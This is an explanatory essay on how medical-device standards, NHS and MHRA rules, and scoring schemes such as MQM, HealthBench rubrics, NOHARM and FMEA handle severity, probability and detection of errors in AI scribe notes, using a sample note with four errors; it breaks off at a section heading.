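Risk normally includes probability, but when a manufacturer classifies software under IEC 62304, "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1." The manufacturer may still consider how likely the failure is to hurt someone.

The reason given in the 2006 text, which Johner Institute quotes in an article, was that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software defects with traditional statistical methods. Hardware failures are easier to estimate because engineers can count how many valves wear out in a year and expect a similar number the next year. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake causes a failure whenever a user happens to meet the conditions that trigger it. Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software, published by BSI, the British standards body, therefore advises analysts to look for functions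 and defects that could be dangerous instead of estimating probabilities. In most cases, according to the guidance, they have to evaluate the risk on "the severity of the harm alone".

The rule also prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the stricter classes by supplying its own estimate, for example that its software will fail once in a billion uses. With conventional software, nobody could easily prove such an estimate right or wrong. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* notes that without a trustworthy failure rate for the software, it may be impossible to prove that a system meets a numerical safety target.

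Some auditors took the broad 2006 wording to mean that manufacturers had to assume throughout their risk analysis that the software was certain to fail. Almost no stand-alone program could then have had an acceptable risk, since it has no surrounding hardware to catch its mistakes. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the international working group, told Johner Institute that the assumption was meant only for classification, not for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The 2015 amendment made this explicit, so a manufacturer may now use a realistic failure rate in its risk analysis but must ignore that rate when it chooses the class.

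### Where single errors come in

IEC 62304 does deal with individual errors in a few places. For example, a manufacturer must word software requirements so that someone can set test criteria and run the tests. "The note must be accurate" would fail this condition. "The note must include every drug allergy the patient mentions" comes much closer, although a tester would still need to know what counts as a mention.

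The standard also covers defects known at the time of release. It defines an "anomaly" as any condition that deviates from what is expected, based on either a specification or "someone's perceptions or experiences". All four errors in the sample note are anomalies under this definition, including the misspelling. Before releasing the software, the manufacturer must list the known anomalies and, for classes B and C, check that none of them contributes to an unacceptable risk. This works well for an ordinary bug, such as a date that displays wrongly in one time zone. For a scribe, the list would have to include entries like "sometimes omits an allergy", and a manufacturer can't judge whether that is acceptable without knowing how often it happens.

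After release, users and testers can report problems. A problem report covers actual or potential behaviour that someone considers unsafe, unsuitable for the intended use or contrary to the specification, and it must include how critical the problem is, for example to safety or performance. E1 would get a high criticality because it affects safety. A manufacturer could reject a report of E4 as insignificant, which IEC 62304 expressly permits. This criticality rating is the closest the standard comes to a severity grade for a single error, but the standard provides no scale for it. The manufacturer also has to look for trends in the reports, but errors that no reader notices won't appear in them.

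The treatment of bought-in software is more promising. Many scribes rely on a general-purpose language model that another company developed. IEC 62304 classes such a component as "software of unknown provenance", meaning that it was already available and wasn't made for this device. Team-NB says that the standard makes no assumptions about how such a component was developed. The manufacturer has to specify what the component should do and test it on a sufficient set of representative cases. Researchers do something similar when they sample a scribe's notes. But the manufacturer has to decide for itself how many cases are sufficient and how many may fail.

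IEC 62304 leaves it to other standards to determine whether the finished notes are good enough for patients. AAMI's text excludes validation of the final device, even when it consists entirely of software.

### Severity and probability in ISO 14971

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Analysts often split the probability in two. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

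P(harm) = P1 × P2.

Johner Institute illustrates the chain with software that displays the wrong medication. If no one notices the mistake, the patient may take the wrong drug and, depending on how their body tolerates it, suffer anaphylactic shock.

E1 follows nearly the same path. The hazard is the missing allergy. The hazardous situation arises when somebody relies on the note and the patient takes penicillin, and the harm is the allergic reaction. P1 therefore combines the probabilities that the scribe omits the allergy, that the doctor signs the note without noticing, and that a later prescriber chooses penicillin without asking. P2 is the probability that this patient then has a reaction. Reactions range from a rash to fatal shock, so an analyst would need a separate P2 for each level of severity.

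Where P1 ends and P2 begins is partly a matter of choice. An analyst could say that the hazardous situation begins when the doctor signs the faulty note, which would raise P1 and lower P2 by the same factor. The probability of harm would stay the same, but two manufacturers' values of P1 are comparable only if both end P1 at the same point.

### One patient or several

Under DCB0129, a supplier grades the consequences of each hazard on five levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. The level depends on the harm and on whether it affects one patient or several. In simplified form, the scale looks like this:

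| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe but temporary injury | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury with a slow recovery | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with a quick recovery, or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

The supplier combines the level with a likelihood to get a risk rating. E1 on its own is major, because it could kill the patient in the sample note. But if the hazard is "the scribe omits allergies" and the scribe is used in thousands of consultations, the same omission becomes catastrophic, because several patients could die.

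Both grades are defensible. A supplier has to think about the whole product, so it can reasonably treat a defect that could kill several people as worse than one that could kill only one. But the second column causes a problem in a requirement that already limits how often an error may occur. The number of patients affected depends partly on how often the scribe makes the error, so frequency would count twice, in both the severity level and the permitted rate. A hospital that adopts the scale to grade errors in individual notes should therefore use only the one-patient column.

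DCB0129 is still useful to such a hospital when it buys a scribe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask for the supplier's clinical safety case report and for evidence on the rate of errors and omissions. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the buyer also prepares its own safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the scribe. The guidance tells buyers to define accuracy metrics and leaves the target numbers to them, though it suggests 99.9% as an example target for uptime.

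### Comparing two scribes

Assuming that software will fail is prudent when a company is deciding how carefully to build it, but useless for choosing between two finished scribes, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that scribe X omits 4% of the drug allergies patients mention and scribe Y omits 1%. With either scribe, the doctor misses half of the omissions. One in twenty of the patients whose allergy is missing from the signed note later takes the drug, and one in five of those patients has a reaction.

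| | Scribe X | Scribe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scribe omits the allergy | 4% | 1% |
| P1 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| P2 | 20% | 20% |
| Reactions, using the measured omission rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactions, assuming the omission is certain | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

By the measured rates, scribe Y is four times safer. Assuming that the omission is certain makes the two scribes look equally dangerous, and far more dangerous than they are.

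The assumption is also weak for free text because a scribe can fail in many ways. Medical Device HQ, a training firm, gives the example of software that always picks one of five drugs at random. Even if the software is certain to fail, the chance that it picks one particular wrong drug is only 20%. A scribe's note could be missing an allergy or contain a wrong date, an invented examination or some other error. "The software fails" is therefore too vague for a risk calculation, which requires the probability of each kind of error.

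The usual reason for avoiding such probabilities is weaker for scribes. A well-made conventional program may fail so rarely that a tester could run it for years without seeing a dangerous failure, but the CREOLA experiments showed that scribes make errors often enough for testers to count them. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) argues that engineers can take a machine-learning component's measured error rate, add a margin for untested cases, and use the result to work out how likely a hazard is.

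However, sampling notes measures only the first part of P1, the omission rate. It doesn't measure how many omissions doctors catch or how often later prescribers rely on the notes. If the same doctors would use either scribe, these later steps may be similar enough that we can tell which scribe is safer from the omission rates alone. But they may also differ, for example if one scribe's errors are harder to spot.

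A language model can have a stable failure rate even when its faults are systematic, provided the mix of consultations stays the same. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) points out that IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, not random, and that problems such as biased training data fit this description. For example, a scribe that transcribes a certain accent poorly will keep doing so. A safety engineer could therefore object that a failure rate is the wrong concept, but the rate is still meaningful if it is understood to depend on the consultations as much as on the scribe. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* suggests a comparison with hardware, which fails at different rates at different temperatures. For a scribe, the equivalents include accents, speech disorders and microphone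 position, all of which NHS England warns can affect the results. A rate measured with actors in a quiet room may not hold for a busy clinic, and a new version of the underlying model would need a new measurement.

A manufacturer also cannot use code coverage to estimate how often the scribe fails. For conventional software, Johner Institute suggests that a company that follows good practice and tests nearly all of its code can assume at most one failure per hundred uses. But a language model runs practically all of its text-producing code to write a single note, so a tester could reach full coverage on the first note and learn almost nothing about how often the scribe omits allergies.

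### Can a sentence have a severity?

A strict reader of ISO 14971 would reject the practice of grading errors in notes, because they would assign severity to the situation in which someone uses the output, not to the output itself. In the definitions that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes from the standard, severity measures the possible consequences of a hazard, and harm means injury or damage, which a sentence is not. Team-NB gives the example of software that flips a medical image. The flipped image is the hazard, the hazardous situation arises when a doctor mistakes the left side of the body for the right, and the harm occurs when the doctor amputates the wrong leg. If the doctor looks at the patient's leg first and notices the discrepancy, no harm occurs.

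E3, the wrong date in the sample note, supports this view because its severity depends on what happened on that date. A list that gave every wrong date the same grade would misjudge the severity for some patients.

But ISO 14971 also has manufacturers analyse risks before anyone has used the device, by asking what could go wrong in its intended use and foreseeable misuse. A hospital can do the same for a note by specifying who will read it and for what purpose. A reviewer who follows Gates and colleagues' instructions then grades the error for that specified use, which is compatible with the standard's definitions.

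The objection still has some force because a clinical note has no fixed set of readers. It is easier to foresee a doctor using the note to order a repeat prescription next week than an insurer or a surgeon reading it ten years later. A requirement therefore has to specify which uses it covers, and its severity grades hold only for those uses.

### Two levels instead of three

The second edition of IEC 62304 will probably drop classes A, B and C. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft has two levels of process rigour. Level I essentially replaces class A, and level II replaces B and C. An earlier draft, *Health software* (iTeh Standards, 2021), since abandoned, already referred to a "software process rigor level".

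In July 2026 Johner Institute reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and planned to issue a second within weeks. The official forecast for publication was October 2028, but the institute expected the final draft no earlier than 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029. The old classes may also remain in use in practice, since German committee members have discussed letting manufacturers distinguish between B and C within level II.

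The change would make the classification even less useful for grading errors, because software that could cause a minor injury would share a level with software that could kill. The level would still serve the standard's own purpose of describing how to develop the software. The draft's scope matters more for scribes. According to the page for BSI's *Medical device software*, the draft covers health software that uses AI, including software that isn't a medical device, but excludes data quality and the "validation of emergent characteristics or functionality" of AI. An omitted allergy is a failure of what the model has learned to do, so a manufacturer would have to find a test for it elsewhere.

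### Do these rules apply to AI scribes?

In Britain, whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests billing and diagnosis codes for conditions mentioned in the conversation, as long as a clinician reviews the output. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval.

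This reversed the position in NHS England's April 2025 guidance, which PharmiWeb reported had classified scribes that summarise as medical devices. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, attributes some of the earlier uncertainty to an ambiguously worded MHRA document from February 2025.

Marketing can determine whether a scribe is a medical device. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that works exactly like an exempt one but counts as a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Both scribes could omit the same penicillin allergy from the same note, but only one manufacturer would have to comply with device law. That manufacturer would probably use IEC 62304, a voluntary standard that gives regulators a recognised way to assess the software. Under the British rules, the device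 would be in class I or IIa, and only class IIa requires certification by an outside body. These device classes don't correspond to IEC 62304's software safety classes A, B and C, so a low-risk device could contain class C software.

DCB0129 applies in England whether or not a product is a medical device, since NHS England states that its safety requirements cover all digital products used in the NHS. For most scribes, DCB0129 is therefore more relevant than IEC 62304, even though IEC 62304 is much better known.

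In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including administrative software, certain electronic record systems, and some tools that make recommendations to clinicians who can check the reasoning for themselves. A scribe that only drafts a note for a doctor to review is probably not a medical device, but one that analyses the consultation to reach a diagnosis may be. Its manufacturer could then use IEC 62304, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises.

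The British exemption relies heavily on the clinician's review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders signed jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for checking and approving the scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. Such checks appear to fail sometimes. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool gave a patient a false diagnosis. The tool's registration in the lowest-risk device class required a clinician to review its output, but the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors before they entered the patient's record.

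The patient watchdog Healthwatch England has collected similar cases. It began its research after patients reported that scribes were putting errors into their records (Healthwatch England, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases that the watchdog published in August. In one case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

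These cases show that serious scribe errors can get past the clinician in ordinary use, but not how often scribes make them, because Healthwatch England heard from patients who had noticed something wrong. The NHS in England now uses 27 scribes. Stanciuc writes that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices, which is true of those that only document a consultation but not of those that suggest diagnoses. The NHS's safety investigator had opened an investigation by 10 August, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

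## How do scoring schemes for language models turn errors into a number?

A developer who tries forty prompts in a week can't study a table of graded errors for each one, and a hospital comparing six scribes wants to know which is best. Both want a single number for each prompt or scribe. The usual method is to give each error points for its severity and add them up to get a weighted score. Researchers now score language models this way, but the idea came from telephone factories almost a century ago.

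### Demerits for telephone equipment

*A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (Dodge, 1928) describes the system Dodge developed at Bell Laboratories for rating telephone equipment. He found the obvious measure, the share of parts without a defect, unsatisfactory for complex products because it counted a scratched part the same as one that didn't work.

Inspectors instead sorted defects into four classes. Class A covered defects that made a unit useless, such as a telephone transmitter without carbon, and class D covered minor flaws of appearance. Classes B and C lay in between. In one of Dodge's examples, a defect cost 100, 60, 25 or 5 "demerits", depending on its class. The quality of the product was then

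demerits per unit = Σ (w × d / n),

where w is the number of demerits for a class of defect, d is how many such defects the inspectors found, n is how many units they inspected, and the sum runs over the classes. For one kind of exchange apparatus, inspectors had found 1,427 defects in 111,351 units, or 0.90 demerits per unit. Class A accounted for 58% of the defects but 83% of the demerits.

Dodge mainly wanted to know whether a product was getting better or worse, so he compared the current figure with one from an earlier base period. He also calculated how much the rating could vary by chance, so that managers would not investigate every dip.

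The weights were supposed to reflect cost, because Dodge judged a defect by the trouble it would cause the consumer, and "trouble costs money". Exact costs were usually impossible to determine, but engineers could estimate relative costs from experience and consumers' complaints. Read as costs, the weights imply that a dead part cost about as much as twenty cosmetic flaws. That comparison makes sense for a telephone company, which pays for both out of the same budget, but it makes less sense for defects liable to injure someone, which Dodge also put in class A, at the same 100 demerits as a dead part.

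### Penalty points for translations

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations, works in much the same way. A reviewer marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives it a type and a severity. *Preliminary Stage*, a page from an MQM tutorial, lists the default multipliers as 0 for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe level, usually called critical. Each type of error also has a weight, normally 1. The score is

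penalty total = Σ (number of errors × severity multiplier × type weight)

score = 100 × (1 − penalty total / number of words).

*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), another page of the tutorial, gives the example of a translation with ten minor errors and two major errors of a type that counts double. A minor error is worth 1 point and a major error 5 before doubling, so the penalty total is 10 + (2 × 5 × 2) = 30. The evaluator then compares the score with a pass mark to get the yes or no that a reliability calculation needs.

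Not everyone who reports an MQM score uses these multipliers, and two scores are comparable only if their multipliers match. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that the MQM standard then recommended a weight of 10 for major errors, and it drops the critical level because "its definition is often context-specific". The penalty for a critical error is 10 points in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) and *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), but 25 in *LQM* (2026).

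With the current defaults, a reviewer might score the sample note like this:

| Error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| E1, missing penicillin allergy | Critical | 25 |
| E2, examination that never took place | Major | 5 |
| E3, wrong date for "yesterday" | Minor for a cold, critical for an overdose | 1 or 25 |
| E4, misspelled clinic name | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | 32 or 56 |

At 300 words, the note scores 89.3 when the date concerns a cold and 81.3 when it concerns an overdose. The cold version would score 94.3 if the multiplier for critical errors were 10. A 300-word note scores 91.7 if its only flaw is the missing allergy, and it scores the same if it includes the allergy but has 25 misspellings.

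The score also depends on which text's words are counted. According to *Preliminary Stage*, evaluators usually count the words of the source text. The choice makes little difference in translation, where the source and the result are similar in length, but a scribe's source is a whole conversation. If the call ran to 1,500 words, the same 32 points would give a score of 97.9.

Clinical notes are also awkwardly short for this method. The tutorial recommends samples of 500 to 5,000 words and advises against linear scoring below 250 words because the results are too uncertain. The European Parliament, which marks translations with a similar formula, treats any sample under 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500, so that one error doesn't ruin a very short text's mark. A hospital could instead pool several notes. Suppose it accepts up to 10 penalty points per 1,000 words and pools ten notes of 300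 words each. If one note omits a penicillin allergy and the other nine are flawless, the batch has 8.3 points per 1,000 words and passes.

### Points from physicians

MQM gives every critical error the same penalty, but OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, varies the points from case to case. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of more than 5,000 conversations written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge checks the answer against each criterion separately. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

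A physician could write such a rubric for the sample note:

- 10 points if the note records the penicillin allergy
- 6 points if it correctly records when the symptoms began
- 4 points if it records the follow-up advice
- −8 points if it records an examination

If the follow-up advice is correct, the note scores 4 − 8 = −4 points out of a possible 20, or −20%. This approach handles E3 better than a fixed table of multipliers because the physician can assign the date 10 points for an overdose and 2 for a cold.

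But a model that loses 8 points for a dangerous error, such as an invented examination, can earn them back with good content elsewhere in the note. The score also depends on what the physician anticipated. If the rubric had no criterion about examinations, the note would score 20% instead of −20%, although it would be just as dangerous. E4 does not affect the score in either case.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

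Farrow and colleagues tested how often rubrics miss serious errors. They had o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, and then had another model insert a single medical error into each answer while leaving the rest as it was. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and omissions. The model that inserted the errors never saw the rubrics, so it could not aim for the gaps in them. An automatic check confirmed that the edit was small enough, and a third model judged whether the error could plausibly affect the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and the altered answer with the same rubric:

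| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, the error most often made no difference to the score. Even the 31.1% for HealthBench overstates how sensitive the rubrics are to errors. A medical error rarely improves an answer, so the 11.2% of cases in which the altered answer won are probably mostly noise from the LLM judge. If noise favours the original just as often, the rubrics responded to the error itself in only about a fifth of the pairs.

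To check whether the ties arose because the inserted errors were trivial, the researchers had 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examine 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their judgements, the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Even if the remaining fifth were harmless and all fell among the ties, more than a third of all pairs would still have contained a significant error that left the score unchanged.

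The better explanation is that a rubric can penalise an error only if one of its criteria covers the altered fact. HealthBench has about 11 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional only about two, which probably explains much of the difference between them. The type of error also matters. Physicians often write criteria about urgency, and when the inserted error was advice to wait despite symptoms that needed attention, the original answer scored higher in 73% of the HealthBench pairs. Few physicians would think to add a criterion for every number that might be wrong, and the figure for wrong doses was only 20%, even though the reviewers strongly agreed that such errors could change treatment.

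Adding more criteria helps only partly. When Farrow and colleagues added one for each type of error they had inserted, the judge caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training data ended. For 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, they also checked each claim against search results. This caught roughly three quarters of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified whether those claims were wrong.

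The researchers planted these errors, and a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Still, the finding matters for any weighted score, because an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score, however many points the scheme assigns to its severity. The problem is smaller for clinical notes if reviewers compare every sentence with the transcript, as CREOLA's did, since they then don't have to predict what the scribe might invent. Developers have also begun to train models on rubric scores, which give a model no signal to avoid the errors that the rubric misses.

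### Harm from what an answer leaves out

The NOHARM benchmark, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models proposed good and bad courses of action for each case, and physicians merged the proposals into 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. An answer makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less. Ratings of 1 and 9 mean that the corresponding error could cause severe harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

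The first version appeared in December 2025. A revision in mid-2026 reports results for 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that base their answers on medical literature. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing and found a severe error in 37% of cases.

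That comparison shows why a scoring scheme has to count omissions. A scheme that counted only false or harmful statements would give a perfect score to an adviser who says nothing, or to a blank clinical note. The worst model's rate of severe errors, 24.6%, was only about a third lower than the rate for giving no advice.

The omission rates need some caution, however. Wu and colleagues found that their LLM judge was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. NOHARM also tests advice rather than notes. A scribe has no duty to recommend a blood test that the doctor never mentioned, so these rates can't be applied to scribes.

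NOHARM produces a weighted score as well. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Precision, P, is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the physicians approved, and recall, R, is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model included. The score combines them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is close to zero if either precision or recall is, so a model can't get a high score by making only a few safe suggestions or by recommending everything on the list. But F1 doesn't show how often a model made a severe error, so a reader also needs the share of cases with such an error, which doesn't depend on the scoring weights.

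### Schemes without severity grades

Some schemes grade statements by the evidence for them, which is easier to check than harm but a poor substitute for it. *CuraView* (Ye, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks hospital discharge summaries, grades each sentence by how well the patient's record supports it and gives the worst grade to sentences that contradict the record. Such a scheme would give the wrong date in the sample note the worst grade whether it concerned a cold or an overdose. It would not grade the missing allergy, because the note has no sentence about it.

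AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores a wrong answer lower than declining to answer. This discourages guessing, and the size of the penalty determines how much. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and declining scores zero. A model that is right with probability p then averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points by answering, so answering beats declining only if p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost three points, p would have to be above 75%.

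A similar rule would suit a scribe that can't make out a dose on the recording, because a visible gap for the doctor to fill is safer than a guess. But a single penalty sets the same threshold for a dose as for the name of a patient's dog. A scribe can also either mark an allergy as unclear, which alerts the doctor, or leave it out without comment, which is E1. A scheme that treated both as declining to answer would reward one of the scribe's most dangerous errors.

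The ARIA pilot, run by the US standards agency NIST, deals with silence more directly. It tested chatbots in three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips (NIST, 2025). Each scenario has a rule for what the chatbot may share and what it must withhold. The chatbot violates the rule if it releases prohibited content, withholds permitted content, or does both. In the meal scenario, suggesting a recipe with an ingredient the user is allergic to is a violation, but so is refusing to provide a recipe, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything.

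A hospital could write the same kind of rule for a scribe, requiring the note to include every drug allergy the patient mentions and to leave out findings that nobody reported. E1 would violate one requirement and E2 the other. E4 would violate neither, because the rule doesn't cover spelling. The people who write the rule decide which errors matter before anyone counts them, so reviewers only have to say whether a violation occurred.

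Deciding whether an output violates a rule can be difficult. Among 964 risk assessments in the pilot, the annotators recorded 185 violations, 445 cases without one, and 111 where they couldn't tell. A plain count of violations would also treat a missing allergy and a missing appointment time as equal if the rule covered both. NIST plans to explore giving different weights to the indicators it combines into its overall scores, which would again raise the question of how large the weights should be.

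### How the weights can decide the winner

Suppose two scribes, System X and System Y, each write 100 notes. System X makes 60 minor errors and 2 major ones. System Y makes only 5 minor errors and 1 major one, but also 2 critical ones. The table scores both systems using the multipliers from the translation studies, NOHARM's weights (treating mild, moderate and severe as minor, major and critical), and a steeper set. A lower total is better.

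| Weights for minor, major and critical errors | System X | System Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10 (some translation studies) | 70 | 30 | Y |
| 1, 8, 24 (NOHARM) | 76 | 61 | Y |
| 1, 5, 25 (MQM default) | 70 | 60 | Y |
| 1, 10, 100 | 80 | 215 | X |

The notes and severity grades are the same in every row. With minor errors at 1 point and major ones at 5, the two systems tie when a critical error counts for 30 points. Y wins at MQM's default of 25, but X would win at 35. If the critical errors are omitted penicillin allergies, most doctors would surely prefer X.

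The weights can't always change the order. Let A be the number of all errors, B the number of errors that are at least major, and C the number of critical ones. The total can then be written as

total = w₁A + (w₂ − w₁)B + (w₃ − w₂)C,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for minor, major and critical errors. As long as worse errors have larger weights, none of the three terms can be negative. A system with lower values of A, B and C therefore has the lower total whatever the weights are. In the example, A, B and C are 62, 2 and 0 for X and 8, 3 and 2 for Y. X has more errors overall but fewer serious ones, so the result depends on the weights. Anyone who publishes a ranking could make this check in a minute and report which comparisons depend on the weights.

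### What a weight implies

A weight of 25 for critical errors and 1 for minor ones makes one critical error count the same as 25 minor ones. If a developer changes a prompt so that the scribe drops one more allergy but makes 26 fewer spelling mistakes, the score improves. The weights stay the same however many errors there are, so enough misspellings can outweigh any number of missing allergies.

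Dodge could defend such a rate by pointing to costs. The weights in newer schemes often have a different justification. Wu and colleagues searched a grid of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 because switching to neighbouring weights barely changed the ranking of models. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* compares sets of weights by how closely the rankings agree in two random samples of 5,000 translations, and finds that weights of 1, 5 and 10 give the most stable rankings.

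It is useful for rankings to stay stable from sample to sample, but that stability doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Choosing weights only for stability may even lead a researcher to set them too low for the worst errors. Critical errors are rare, so their number varies a lot between samples, and a large weight magnifies that variation.

A defender of weighted scores could reply that the trade is unavoidable. A hospital that has to buy X or Y must decide whether 2 critical errors are worse than 55 minor errors and 1 major one, even if it writes no weights down. Minor errors matter too, since a doctor has to spend time correcting them. Explicit weights at least let other people see the judgement and challenge it. This is a good argument for publishing the weights along with the count for each severity, but it doesn't show that a single fixed rate is right for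 every clinic, or that a hospital should accept any number of missing allergies in return for better spelling.

Weighted scores are easier to justify during development. Suppose a scribe makes 200 minor errors, 40 major ones and 1 critical one in 100 notes. After a change to the prompt, it makes 150, 30 and 1. With MQM's multipliers, the total falls from 425 to 325, so the developer can see progress after 100 notes. The number of critical errors didn't change, and it could take thousands of notes to tell whether their rate had halved.

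The developer still has to make sure the improvement isn't misleading. Fewer minor errors suggest fewer critical ones only if the two have similar causes. A prompt that makes notes shorter could reduce misspellings and wrong dates because there is less text to get wrong, but make the notes more likely to omit an allergy. The total might fall for months before a critical omission appeared in the sample.

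The trade between error classes creates a loophole in a reliability requirement. If a contract allows 60 points per 100 notes with MQM's multipliers, Y passes and X fails. A supplier whose scribe is over the limit can get under it by correcting the errors that are cheapest to fix, probably spelling and formatting, without fixing the missing allergies. A separate limit for critical errors would close the loophole, because a scribe that exceeded it would fail however few minor errors it made.

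## Which errors are noticed before they do harm?

A limit on critical errors in drafts doesn't settle how many of them reach patients, because a doctor reads each draft before signing it. If a scribe omits an allergy from 2% of its drafts and doctors miss half of those omissions, 1% of signed notes lack an allergy. In general,

errors left after review = errors produced × share missed.

The share of errors missed depends on the type of error, so two types that are equally common in drafts can differ greatly in how often they remain in signed notes. A definition of a fault therefore needs detectability as well as severity, and should keep the two separate. Gates and colleagues tell assessors to grade harm as if nobody had noticed the error. A reviewer who lowered the severity grade of an error because it was obvious, then multiplied its rate by a low share missed, would count its obviousness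 twice.

### Severity, occurrence and detection

Engineers have long rated the chance of catching a problem separately from its severity. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail. It rates each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). The detection scale runs backwards, so a 10 means that the failure will probably escape notice. The team then multiplies the ratings to get the risk priority number, or RPN:

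RPN = S × O × D.

An analysis can cover hundreds of possible failures, and teams used the RPN to decide which to work on first. Quality Digest (2020) shows how this can go wrong with an example of two failures that both have an RPN of 240. The first is rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection. The factory catches nearly every instance before shipping, but any that escape can kill the customer. The second is rated 3, 8 and 10, so the factory catches very few instances, but at worst they annoy someone.

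The standard criticism is that multiplying the ratings has no sound meaning, because they are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If inspectors miss 1% of the failures rated 3 for detection and all of those rated 10, a failure rated 10 is a hundred times as likely to get through, but its RPN is only 3.3 times as high if its other ratings are the same. The RPN also depends on how the team numbers its scale. If the team changed the deadly failure's detection rating from 3 to 4 while keeping every failure in the same order, the RPN would rise from 240 to 320, although the failure itself hadn't changed.

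Carmakers, who have used FMEA since the late 1960s, worked around the problem for years. Quality Digest describes an older approach in which any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever its RPN. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for vehicles, played down RPN thresholds in its 2009 standard. In 2019 the US-based Automotive Industry Action Group and the German industry association VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with "action priority" tables (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from the VDA's quality centre, confirms the change. A team now looks up its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection in a table and reads off a high, medium or low priority. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* describes these priorities as suggestions. The tables give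 most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so a deadly failure no longer ranks the same as an annoying one. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) introduced the same method.

A "high priority" rating helps a design team decide where to start, but a hospital can't use it as a limit on errors. A hospital that has sampled its scribe's notes can replace the ranks for occurrence and detection with the number of errors per note and the share of errors that reviewers miss. Multiplying these gives the number of missed errors per note. Severity has no natural unit, so the hospital should leave it out of the product and use it to decide which limit applies.

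### What doctors miss

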